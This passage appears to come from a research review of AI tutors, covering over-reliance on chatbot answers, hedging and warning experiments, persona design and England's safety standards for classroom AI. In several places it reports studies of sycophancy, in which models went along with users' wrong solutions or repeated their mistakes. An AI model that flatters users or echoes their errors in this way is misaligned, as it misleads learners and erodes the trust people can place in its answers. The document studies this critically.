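About 74% of students' requests to the assistant were for facts, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. Users were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructor fewer questions. These figures fit the idea that an AI tutor can replace other ways of learning, but students who already avoid their instructor may be more likely to try a chatbot.

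### How firmly to read the Maryland result

Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, argues that the evidence doesn't support many of the paper's main claims. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) reports that only about 15% of the students who had access to the assistant used it, and about 40% of those had just one session. Only two instructors ended the term with the tutoring mode switched on. Bartanen thinks that this is hard to call a test of AI tutoring, and that a tool so few students used should have had almost no effect.

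The arithmetic supports him. If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, and they were 15% of the class, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD on average to lower the whole group's grades by 0.37 SD. That drop would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. Even if twice as many students had used it in the courses that showed the larger effect, their grades would have had to fall by more than 1.2 SD on average. At 15% use, participation would have had to fall by 6 SD per user, which is not believable.

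L O L G O P (2026) says in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, a highly critical newsletter article about AI in schools, that grades fell even among students who never used the assistant. Either the assistant affected students who never opened it, or something else lowered the grades. Bartanen quotes the researchers as saying that readers must consider the wider use of AI at the university and in society. An official chatbot on the course page may have made all AI use seem acceptable, leading students to do more of their work with ChatGPT. A difference between the instructors would also fit the lower grades equally well.

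Instructors differ in how strictly they grade and how many quizzes they put online. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, but only 15 instructors had the assistant and 15 did not. A few strict graders in one group could skew the comparison a great deal, even if they taught many students. Statistical methods can account for this, but they are less reliable with so few instructors.

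The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that adding a chatbot to a course doesn't improve grades by itself, and weak evidence that it lowers them by a third of a standard deviation. It provides little evidence about persona, because no group had a warmer or colder assistant. The assistant's persona is also unlikely to have built much trust among the roughly 85% of students who never used it. Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* also reports that many students don't engage with AI tutors.

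### Trust and reflection in a survey

Surveys can measure how much students trust the AI they use, which these trials mostly did not do. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. The students rated their trust in generative AI, how routinely they used it for coursework, and three habits of thought: reflecting on their own understanding, wanting to understand why things work, and thinking critically.

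Students who trusted AI more also used it more (a standardised coefficient of 0.64). Students who used it more reported less reflection (−0.66), less critical thinking (−0.41) and less need to understand (−0.21). On average, students whose use was one standard deviation above the mean reported about two-thirds of a standard deviation less reflection. In the researchers' model, how much students used AI accounted for nearly all of the link between trust and these habits.

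The students at most risk were those who enjoyed technology, tolerated its risks and felt confident with computers. They used AI more and reported less engagement. This pattern was much the same whatever students' year of study or experience with AI.

The published figures contain some errors. For example, the paper reports an indirect link of −0.39 between trust and reflection, but that value falls outside its confidence interval of −0.54 to −0.45. The general pattern doesn't depend on that figure, but the exact numbers may not be reliable.

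Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students hand their thinking over to AI, get worse at it, and then need AI more. They acknowledge that their survey shows associations and not causes, so it can't establish that trust makes students disengage.

The researchers surveyed students only once, so they couldn't observe whether any student's reflection declined. Students who trusted AI reported less reflection than other students did, but they might always have reflected less. Reflecting less could also lead to trust. A student who dislikes puzzling over problems might use ChatGPT to avoid doing so, get good marks, and come to trust it. Her answers would look just like those of a student whose trust had made her reflect less. The researchers chose the direction of the arrows in their model based on theory, and the survey data alone can't confirm that choice.

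Something else could cause both heavy AI use and little reflection. A student with a job and three deadlines may use AI more and reflect less, regardless of what she thinks of its answers. All the measures also come from the same questionnaire, so a student who tends to describe herself harshly might report both. The researchers checked for this sort of bias and found no problem, but such checks can't rule it out.

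To test whether trust itself affects how students study, researchers would have to change it for only some students, for instance by giving the tutor a different persona or warning that it makes mistakes. They would then have to follow both groups' study habits for weeks. If a persona raised trust but reflection stayed the same, the survey's link between trust and reflection would probably have another cause.

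### What viewers write about AI-made lessons

Online comments avoid some problems of questionnaires because nobody asked the commenters to describe themselves. Qadir and Mumtaz collected 72,178 comments on AI-generated debates from two YouTube channels, along with comments on engineering tutorials made by people. However, the commenters were watching videos rather than working with a tutor.

The researchers also read 300 comments closely, half from each kind of video. Viewers of the engineering tutorials thanked the video's creator in 21 comments, while no comments on the AI debates expressed gratitude. About 47% of the debate comments mentioned that AI had produced the debates, often as a joke. In this sample, viewers did not treat AI as a mentor, which does not fit well with the paper's claim of "strong anthropomorphic projection". Some of the jokes gave the AI models personalities, such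 as a greedy one, but they are poor evidence that viewers believed the models had those traits.

The automatic analysis of the full set is harder to interpret. It classified 73% of commenters on the AI debates as "Emotional Broadcasters", but a comment could qualify on length alone if it had at least 100 words. A long, calm argument about ethics could therefore count as emotional, and no person checked the labels.

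About 97% of the comments on AI debates in the smaller sample neither questioned nor affirmed the video's credibility, compared with 91% of those on the tutorials. Qadir and Mumtaz read this as implicit trust, but it could equally mean that people rarely discuss credibility in YouTube comments. Gratitude may also depend on getting help, so students might well thank a chatbot that has just helped them with their homework.

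### How students say they catch errors

Students know that chatbots make things up. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students about AI "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents fluently as fact. Nearly a quarter of the comments about specific problems concerned wrong or non-existent sources. Students also described invented facts, code that looked right but did not run, and chatbots that kept giving the same wrong answer.

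Some students had noticed sycophancy. One said that if you give the model a wrong solution, it may work through the problem your way because "it doesn't want to prove you wrong". Others said that a confident tone had made wrong answers convincing.

When the students explained how they identified hallucinations, 46% of their comments described a check, such as looking in the textbook or running the code. The other comments described impressions, for example that an answer was illogical, too long or lacking in sources. In about 30% of the checks, students relied on the same chatbot, either asking the question again or asking how confident it was. Asking again can expose a guess if the answer changes, but it won't catch a mistake that the model repeats.

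Several students thought the chatbot looks up answers in a database and invents something when it finds nothing. A student who believes this may trust the chatbot too much on common topics, because she assumes the database has the answer.

In these accounts, students can describe only the errors they noticed. The errors that harm learning most are probably the ones they never noticed, as in the statistics lesson with planted errors.

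Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four GPT-5.1 solutions to physics problems, two right and two wrong, and asked whether each was correct. Students accepted only 7.9% of the wrong solutions but rejected 21.1% of the right ones. They judged about 86% of the solutions correctly, compared with the 50% they would have scored by accepting every solution.

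The engineering students did far better than the learners in the statistics lesson, who reported few of the errors. The engineering students had already studied the subject, and the survey asked them to judge every solution, a prompt that students doing homework don't get. The comparison suggests that learners over-rely partly because they don't look for errors, as well as because they can't recognize them.

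Students who used AI more often did worse on this test (a correlation of −0.36). Deutsch and Oca describe this as worse detection of hallucinations, but their score counted correct judgements on all four solutions, and 16 of the 22 mistakes came from rejecting a right answer. Heavy users may have been too suspicious instead of too trusting, and we can't tell which from the correlation. The correlation may also not replicate, since it comes from only 38 students and four questions.

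### Trials have hardly varied persona

Classroom trials have compared many ways of providing an AI tutor but few personas. In the Khanmigo trial, which tested the chatbot and the practice software together, Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year of active participation would raise achievement by 0.14 SD. They note that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy practice, so there is little sign that the chatbot added much.

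Other trials varied the human support or the exercises that accompanied the AI tutor. In *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026), young children used an AI reading program alone or with a human tutor in the room, and human support increased engagement. In a Taiwanese trial that The Hechinger Report describes, every student learned programming with the same AI tutor, and only the order of the problems differed. In the mastery experiment by Oreopoulos and colleagues, combining AI help with required practice produced a small gain of about 3 percentage points over conventional software, according to FutureEd.

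| Trial | What differed between groups |
|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Plain GPT-4, a hint-giving version, or no AI |
| Fischer and colleagues | AI throughout, AI after 10 minutes, or no AI |
| LearnLM team | AI with a human editor, a human tutor, or written hints |
| Liu and colleagues | A course chatbot or none |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Khan Academy with Khanmigo, or the usual lessons |
| Robinson and colleagues | An AI program alone or with a human tutor |
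| The Taiwanese trial | A personalised or fixed order of problems |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | AI help and the amount of practice required |

None of these trials varied the tutor's manner while keeping its help the same, as the better laboratory experiments on tutor characters did. They can show whether a tutor helps or harms students, but not whether a name, a joke or a sympathetic remark made students more likely to believe it. They also mostly measured scores and use, so even a trial that varied persona would also need to measure how often students accepted wrong answers.

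This gap is hard to fill from ordinary use, as a study of the mathematics website Goblins shows. The 6,000 Arizona middle-school pupils in the study could talk aloud to a cartoon avatar of their own teacher. Barshay's *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026) reports that half of them solved at least two problems a week, an unusually high rate for this kind of software. These pupils scored 0.11 SD higher on a standardised year-end test than similar pupils who used Goblins less. Jing Liu, who also led the Maryland trial, suspects that the avatar attracted pupils because it was "like talking to your own teacher".

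He may be right, but Goblins also spoke Spanish and six other languages, and teachers chose which problems to assign. Pupils who used it more may also have been keener on mathematics to begin with. Suppose the website had randomly shown the avatar to half of the 6,000 pupils and given the others the same spoken help without a face. That comparison could have detected an effect on test scores as small as about 0.07 SD, and could have shown whether pupils were more likely to believe a mistake when it came from a cartoon of their own teacher.

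## Experiments on warnings, expressed uncertainty and other remedies

A remedy for over-reliance has to make learners accept fewer wrong answers while keeping them willing to use correct ones. A tutor that students stopped using would meet the first goal but teach them nothing. Some students already make little use of the help they have. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, nearly 48% of learners used ChatGPT only once before stopping, though some may not have needed it again.

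Most experiments on remedies involved adults answering quiz questions rather than students learning a subject, and few varied the tutor's persona.

### Warning pupils that the tutor may be wrong

Nagashima and colleagues tested a warning in a classroom study of 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo in autumn 2025. The pupils practised solving pairs of linear equations with software in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints and feedback. A pop-up message appeared each time the software introduced one of three solution methods. For 12 randomly chosen pupils in each of seven classes, the message warned that Maddox could make mistakes and told them to think critically about his guidance. The other pupils saw "Please read Maddox's messages carefully!"

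Maddox made no mistakes in either version, because the researchers had written his hints in advance. Any effect therefore came from the message.

Pupils who saw the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step on average, compared with 0.75 for the others, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The groups did not differ significantly in error rate or in time per step. Class cancellations kept many pupils from taking the post-test, so it is unknown whether the warning affected what they learned.

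Pupils responded to a warning about Maddox by asking it for more help, which seems odd. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that pupils may have doubted a message and asked for another hint to clarify it, which would be a way of being careful. Or the warning may have made them less sure of their own work, so they wanted more support. The researchers also acknowledge that frequent requests can be a sign of help abuse.

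As with the Cognitive Tutors, the number of hint requests doesn't show whether pupils were being careful or dependent. The averages give little evidence that the warned pupils were being careful. Comparing hints should take time and prevent errors, but these pupils were neither significantly slower nor more accurate. However, they did take about 18% longer per step, and times varied so much that a real difference could have gone undetected.

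The experiment also can't show whether a warning helps pupils reject a wrong hint, because none of the hints were wrong. The warning did not put pupils off asking for help, which is some reassurance about the other goal.

Results are mixed when the advice is faulty. In an experiment by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, people classified images with an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse, according to TRR 318, the German research centre behind the study.

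A disclaimer worked better in one of two tasks in a larger experiment. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 American adults answered two hard logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

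On the logic questions, the reminder was the only one of three remedies that made people significantly better at following good advice and ignoring bad advice. On the jars, it made people follow the advice less without making them more selective. Each person saw only four pieces of advice, and Bo and colleagues caution that over a longer period people may develop alarm fatigue, learning to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded.

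### Why a constant hedge carries no information

A tutor can also express doubt, for example by starting a reply with "I'm not sure, but". If every reply starts this way, the hedge can't help a learner tell which replies are wrong.

Suppose a tutor answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, and a student has time to check 25 answers. If the tutor hedges on all 100, she can't use the hedges to decide which answers to check. She can do no better than choose 25 at random, and she will find 5 of the 20 errors on average.

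Now suppose the tutor hedges on 25 answers, 15 of which are wrong. Hedged answers are then wrong 60% of the time, and unhedged ones only about 7%. If the student checks the 25 hedged answers, she finds 15 errors with the same effort.

| Tutor | Hedged answers that are wrong | Unhedged answers that are wrong | Errors found in 25 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | None hedged | 20% | 5 |
| Always hedges | 20% | None unhedged | 5 |
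| Hedges on 25 answers at random | 20% | 20% | 5 |
| Hedges mostly when wrong | 60% | 7% | 15 |

A student who thought the tutor was never wrong can still learn something from a hedge that is the same on every answer, but only the first time she sees it. The hedge may also make her less willing to accept anything the tutor says, including its right answers.

Li and colleagues found something similar in a follow-up to their statistics experiment, in which learners had rarely reported planted errors. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on their learning were mixed. They concluded that the signal needed to be more credible and that learners needed to stay engaged even when they stopped using the chatbot. The effects on learning were probably mixed because learners who give up on a chatbot also lose its good explanations.

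In another quasi-experiment, the researchers tested a chatbot that gave shorter replies. Learners detected more of its errors in logic, perhaps because a gap in an argument is easier to see with less text around it. But they did not use other resources more, which they would need to do to catch a false fact. If brevity itself helps, a persona that adds greetings and encouragement to every explanation may make errors harder to spot.

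### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

An earlier experiment tested whether including the word "I", one of the most common social cues in chatbots, changes the effect of a hedge. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 American adults answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions, while a fourth group had no AI. Everyone could also search the web.

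One group saw answers from the engine with no hedges. The other two groups saw hedges on half the answers, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate that an answer was wrong.

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the engine less often than people who saw none (75% versus 81%) and got more questions right (73% versus 64%). Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these were not significant. People with no AI got 74% right, so this unreliable engine did not improve accuracy even with first-person hedges.

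Random hedges don't show which answers are wrong, but they can prompt people to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. When the engine was wrong, they got 52% of questions right if it hedged and 44% if it did not. When the engine was right, hedging lowered their accuracy only from 92% to 89%. A random hedge can therefore help a learner who responds by checking, although checking takes time.

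When the engine gave a wrong answer without hedging, people in the first-person group still answered correctly more often than people who never saw a hedge (44% against 33%), but people in the impersonal group did not. This suggests that first-person hedges made people doubt the engine in general, while impersonal ones made them doubt only the hedged answer.

People's own explanations fit this. Those who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the AI's limitations (21% compared with 7%), while those who saw impersonal hedges were more likely to blame conflicting information or a hard question. These comparisons were exploratory, so they need replicating.

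Both kinds of hedge have a drawback for a tutor. First-person hedges made people less inclined to use the engine in future, though they did not make it seem more humanlike. Impersonal hedges lowered accuracy more when the engine was right, from 95% to 83%.

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of the time for "I am certain it's". A tutor that uses one of these phrases as part of its persona could therefore change how often students believe it without changing its accuracy. Microsoft's design guide *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* presents first-person hedges as a promising way to reduce over-reliance but warns that such remedies can backfire and need testing with real users.

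Signals of doubt that vary from one answer to another can also be uninformative. Another remedy that Bo and colleagues tested highlighted words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability. It changed people's reliance less than the other two remedies and gave them a worse impression of the advice. A word's probability can be a poor guide to whether the answer is right, because a low probability may only mean that a correct idea could be worded in several ways, and a wrong idea may be stated in very predictable words.

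### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A tutor can give learners material for judging its answers instead of expressing doubt. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* with 308 American adults. They used the same kind of quiz as the companion-video experiment and the same fictional model, Theta, which was again wrong on half the questions. Theta gave either an answer alone or an answer with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

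The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last two columns give the number of questions people would get right if Theta were right 50% or 90% of the time, assuming they agreed with it at the same rates.

| Theta gave | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Questions right if Theta is 50% accurate | Questions right if Theta is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
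| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations increased people's agreement with Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

The best choice depends on how reliable the tutor is. Sources alone gave the best results with a model that was wrong half the time. By this calculation, adding an explanation becomes worthwhile once the model is right more than about 57% of the time, which a modern tutor should easily exceed on school subjects. Students also need explanations to learn, a benefit this quiz did not measure.

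Of the 308 people given sources, 189 never opened one, so any benefit most people got from the sources came without reading them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. Most of those who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer.

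Sources also made people more confident in their answers, including when Theta was wrong. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues warn that false or broken links might only make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

Some of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent.

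Unlike in the companion-video experiment, contradictions appeared only in wrong answers, so they were a useful sign of error, as hedges are when they appear mainly in wrong answers. But only three questions had contradictory explanations, and people may have found those answers easier to doubt for other reasons.

### Requiring an attempt first

A student who writes down an answer before getting help has done some of the thinking and can compare that answer with the tutor's reply. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a homework tool for mathematical proofs that requires students to submit an attempt before it critiques their work. However, the study related how often students used AI to how well they later wrote proofs without it, so it can't isolate the effect of requiring an attempt. As the paper notes, struggling students may also use AI more because they need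 more help.

The experiment by Bo and colleagues can't isolate the effect of answering first either, because every participant had to answer before seeing the advice. The researchers wanted to keep people engaged and thought that showing the advice immediately could artificially inflate over-reliance. But answering first did not make people good at judging advice. They got 36% of the logic questions right alone and 46% with advice, and would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice when one of them was right.

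The experiment did test another kind of friction, giving one group GPT-4o's reasoning without its final answer, so that they had to work out the answer themselves. The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues withheld answers for a similar reason. People who received only the reasoning were better at keeping their own answer when the advice was bad, on both the logic questions and the jars. But they took much longer to process the advice, and on the jars they were also more likely to ignore good advice.

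*From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) describes how students overuse help when it takes too little effort to get, and give up on correcting their mistake when it takes too much. Making students wait may not be worthwhile, since it did not improve scores in the Berlin reading experiment by Fischer and colleagues.

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment in which people used a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. Paying them to be accurate raised their accuracy from 9% to 16%, but people without AI got 27%. More effort therefore helps, but the nuisance of checking isn't the only reason people accept wrong answers. They also need to recognise when the model is wrong.

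### Teaching learners about AI

A short lesson about how chatbots work may not be enough to reduce over-reliance. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned some high-school students to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it. All the students then solved mathematics puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Overall, they adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. Reading the text did not significantly reduce this rate, and according to the University of Warwick's summary of the study, it made students more likely to ignore correct recommendations.

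Practice may work better than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop in which they tried out prompts, judged the replies and revised the prompts. Two days later, these pupils and a control group solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

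Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted fewer of the poor prompts than the control group (51.5% against 66.7%) but about as many of the good ones (74.4% against 79.2%). When they did use a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the control group. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored slightly higher on the problems (11.4 out of 20, against 10.3).

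A remedy should produce this selectivity, but the evidence for it is limited. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Of the 116 pupils in the analysis, only 40 were in the control group, and 27 others who had attended the workshop missed the test. The difference between the workshop's effects on poor and good prompts was not itself significant. All the pupils had the chatbot during the test, so their scores don't show what they could do alone.

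Training might also help people get less sycophantic answers. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested this on 60 adults, averaging 50 years old, who had little experience with chatbots. In each of four imagined survival scenarios, participants ranked items alone, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and submitted a final version. They received the training after the second scenario.

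All participants watched a video about AI that explained sycophancy. The control group then learned general techniques for writing clear prompts, while the other group learned to leave their own assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence. The experiment compared these two kinds of training and had no untrained group.

The training on sycophancy made GPT-4o less likely to copy people's mistakes exactly. The odds that it gave an item the same wrong rank as the person fell by about three-quarters relative to the control group. But the training did not significantly reduce how many of people's mistakes GPT-4o repeated overall, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. Before the training, the trained group's mistakes had also matched GPT-4o's more closely than the control group's had, so some of the improvement may have happened anyway.

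The results also suggest a drawback to requiring an attempt first. People whose initial rankings were worse got worse advice from GPT-4o, and the more of their mistakes it repeated, the less accurate their final rankings were. People who ranked badly may also have written worse prompts, so the first attempt may not have caused the worse advice. But in Arvin's simulations, just mentioning a wrong answer made models less accurate. A tutor that sees a student's attempt may therefore repeat the student's mistakes.

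## Designing a persona that does not invite unwarranted trust

England's Department for Education wants companies to remove most humanlike cues from software for pupils. Xiao and colleagues think designers should adjust the cues to suit the user, the task and the system's abilities. Others would allow a tutor any degree of friendliness, provided it never changes the facts. Kasneci and Kasneci roughly agree, since they accept a tutor that corrects mistakes gently but not one that avoids correcting them to be gentle.

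The right persona for an AI tutor depends partly on which harm the designer wants to prevent. A pupil might believe the tutor's mistakes, let it do her homework, or confide in it instead of an adult. Removing the tutor's face and name may help prevent the confiding but do little about the other two harms.

### England's product safety standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) is guidance for companies that supply AI products to schools and colleges. It is not law, but parts of it overlap with data protection and online safety laws. The first version (2025) described outcomes and left the methods to suppliers. The update of 19 January 2026 is much more specific about persona.

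Suppliers should avoid names, avatars and characters that could suggest personhood, identity or agency. Their products should not use statements such as "I think", and should describe what the software does instead, as in "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data". The department allows an exception for short roleplay with a teaching purpose, if the product clearly frames it as roleplay and sets it apart visually. A French lesson could therefore include a shopkeeper character, but only for the duration of the exercise.

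Under the rules, a product should also not tell pupils "You can trust me", ask about their feelings or try to build a relationship with them. The department counts flattery and unjustified confidence as manipulation, along with using guilt or fear to motivate pupils. Scooter, the animated dog that showed displeasure when pupils gamed a Cognitive Tutor, would probably break the rule on guilt or fear, even though pupils gamed the system less when he was there.

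Other rules aim to stop pupils relying on the product to think for them. By default, it should start with hints or partial steps and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. It should report to teachers how often pupils ask it to do the work for them, for instance by clicking a button that reveals the answer. Switching from a coaching mode to one that gives full solutions more readily should take some effort or need a teacher's approval.

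Bridget Phillipson, the education secretary, justified the persona rules in her *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit* by saying that AI that mimics human social cues can foster "unhealthy levels of trust and disclosure" in children. The evidence on trust is weaker than she suggested, because humanlike cues often failed to change what people did with advice. But the department put these rules in a section on emotional and social development, where the main worry is dependence. Experiments in which adults classify ships or answer trivia questions provide little evidence about whether a lonely child will become attached to a chatbot.

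The persona rules do much less to prevent false beliefs. If Maya, the imaginary tutor who said that 6 ÷ ½ is 3, had no name, gave no praise and never said "I", the software could still display "This system calculates 3". Automation bias might even make the impersonal version more convincing. The rule about giving hints first would help more, since it gives the pupil a chance to work out 12 herself before she sees an answer.

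Banning "I" may also make hedges less effective, since only the first-person hedges significantly improved accuracy in the medical-question experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues. That is a good reason to test the impersonal wording on pupils before making it compulsory, though one experiment with adults doesn't show that the department is wrong.

### What pupils asked for

The department helped write the opening statements for a consultation that ended about five weeks before the department published the standards. Davies's *Generative AI in Education* describes workshops with over 1,000 pupils aged 10 to 18 (Years 6 to 13) at 23 schools and other settings in England. The pupils heard about the benefits and problems of AI, voted on statements, and added their own.

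Nearly all pupils agreed that AI tools need official checks for safety, accuracy and bias, even if this means schools wait longer for the latest models. A clear majority of groups agreed that AI tutors should never discuss personal issues such as friendships or family problems. Pupils also opposed tools that pretend to have feelings, though some thought light encouragement could help. Some wanted tools that express uncertainty or that teach step by step without giving direct answers.

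In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies writes that many of the updates reflect these discussions. That seems accurate for the rules on full solutions and emotional talk. The persona rules go further than the pupils did, because the pupils objected to pretend feelings, which is different from objecting to a name or the word "I". Some pupils even suggested customising the tool's tone of voice.

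The consultation measured what pupils want, and they can't be expected to know which cues would mislead them. But some Year 6 pupils mentioned a benefit that adults might overlook, which is that "AI can't get mad at you". If that makes a nervous child willing to try, a persona with convincing moods would remove that benefit.

### A named robot and a certification scheme

Skye is a spoken maths tutor with a name and an avatar. Its maker, Third Space Learning, says it meets the DfE's safety standards for generative AI products. The company's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* describes the avatar as "plainly a robot, a blue blob with headphones". Skye uses task-focused language and refers personal matters to a trusted adult. When a pupil asked about its favourite film, it went back to the maths.

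Whether Skye complies with the department's rule depends on how one reads it. The department objects to names and avatars that "could give an impression of personhood, identity or agency", and Skye's blue blob may not give that impression. But children hugged a talking soft toy and told it they loved it, so they may not treat something as a tool just because it doesn't look like a person. Third Space Learning could better settle the question by asking pupils what they think Skye is.

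Skye has a stronger safeguard against false beliefs because it can teach only from lessons that teachers have written and checked. This is one way to keep a persona while limiting the damage it can do. It also makes an LLM tutor less useful, since a pupil who asks an unexpected question may be steered back to the lesson.

Others also find the standards hard to interpret. AIEOU's *Call for Submissions*, from a group at Oxford, asks for examples of products that meet them, products that fail, and difficult cases in between. Davies suspects that many tools already in schools don't comply, and notes that suppliers often build on models tuned for sycophancy and quick answers.

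The guidance may soon matter more because the department plans to certify products itself, and ministers may make participation a legal requirement if too few companies take part (Lucas, 2026, *Ed tech certification scheme*). *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (Tes, 2026) reports that the proposals cover AI tutoring tools and would require companies to design products to minimise emotional or developmental harm to children.

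A week after that announcement, the minister Paul Waugh said that schools should not use AI chatbots at all (Tes, *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*, 2026). Taken literally, his statement would rule out many of the tutors the department proposes to certify.

### The criticism of Aila

The department had itself endorsed Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant with a human-sounding name. Aila comes from Oak National Academy, a publicly funded body that provides teaching materials. In *Oak National Academy’s Aila, Education AI Companies and the Anthropomorphising of AI*, Clarke (2026) argues that Oak's website presents Aila in humanlike terms and that the government's support makes this presentation seem legitimate.

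Clarke measured the wording with AnthroScore, a program that hides the product's name in a sentence and uses a language model to estimate how likely each pronoun is to fill the gap. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "he" or "she" to that of "it". A score of 0 means human and nonhuman pronouns are equally likely, and a score of 1 means a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely.

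Aila averaged 1.75, meaning a human pronoun was nearly six times as likely as "it". Three commercial products scored between 1.79 and 2.27. A sentence that called Khanmigo an "always-available" writing coach scored 6.24, meaning a human pronoun was about 500 times as likely.

These scores are an unreliable basis for ranking companies. Clarke lists three scored sentences for Aila and only one for each of the others, so a single phrase about a coach put Khanmigo far ahead. The measure also penalises honest descriptions. "Aila is an AI lesson assistant" scored 1.66, although nobody reading it would think Aila was a person.

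Clarke also asked 155 educators whether the words "helper" or "assistant" would affect how likely they were to try an educational AI. Of these, 103 said the wording would make them more likely to try it, 15 said less likely, and 37 said it would make no difference. This suggests the wording helps sell software, but it doesn't show that teachers would trust Aila's lesson plans more, or check them less, once they had Aila.

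Aila also differs from the other tutors in this field because teachers use it, not pupils. The department applies its persona rules to products for learners, so Aila's name doesn't break them. A teacher should be better than a pupil at spotting mistakes, but any she misses could reach a class of 30.

Clarke instead proposes presenting AI as a collaborator or "dialogic partner" that helps create knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the criticism of Aila, because a partner sounds at least as human as an assistant.

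### What AI companies publish, and the law

The large AI companies mostly keep the persona and set rules for its honesty. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to flatter users or always agree with them, and to express uncertainty when it matters. In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be warm without sacrificing honesty for tact. Claude has a name and says "I", so it would fail a strict reading of the English rules even if it were never sycophantic.

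These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, even recent models gave in to users in at least a quarter of the conversations designed to elicit this behavior.

The companies deal with homework separately, through study modes. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini the following month. Both lead students through a problem with questions and steps. At launch, students could switch OpenAI's version off mid-conversation. This suits an adult who has understood the point, but a tired 14-year-old can use it to get the answer, which is why the English standards call for some friction.

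Laws on humanlike AI were mostly written for companion chatbots, but some could apply to tutors. California's companion chatbot law, which took effect in January 2026, covers systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time. A tutor might fall under this definition if it remembers a pupil and chats about her weekend, but probably not if it sticks to algebra. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

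The European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions from people's faces, voices or other biometric data in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An AI tutor in a school therefore can't use a webcam to infer that a pupil is bored, but it can respond when she types that she is fed up. The Act also requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. Telling pupils this may correct a false belief about what the tutor is, but many people who know they are using AI still accept its mistakes.

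### Fitting the persona to the learner and task

Xiao and colleagues object that research on humanlike AI has concentrated on its dangers and given designers little guidance on when humanlike design helps. They treat the overall strength of a system's cues as something the designer adjusts to match what the system can do. If a tutor looks more capable than it is, users may feel uneasy or reject it. They don't recommend making systems as humanlike as possible, and they want clear signals that the system is not human.

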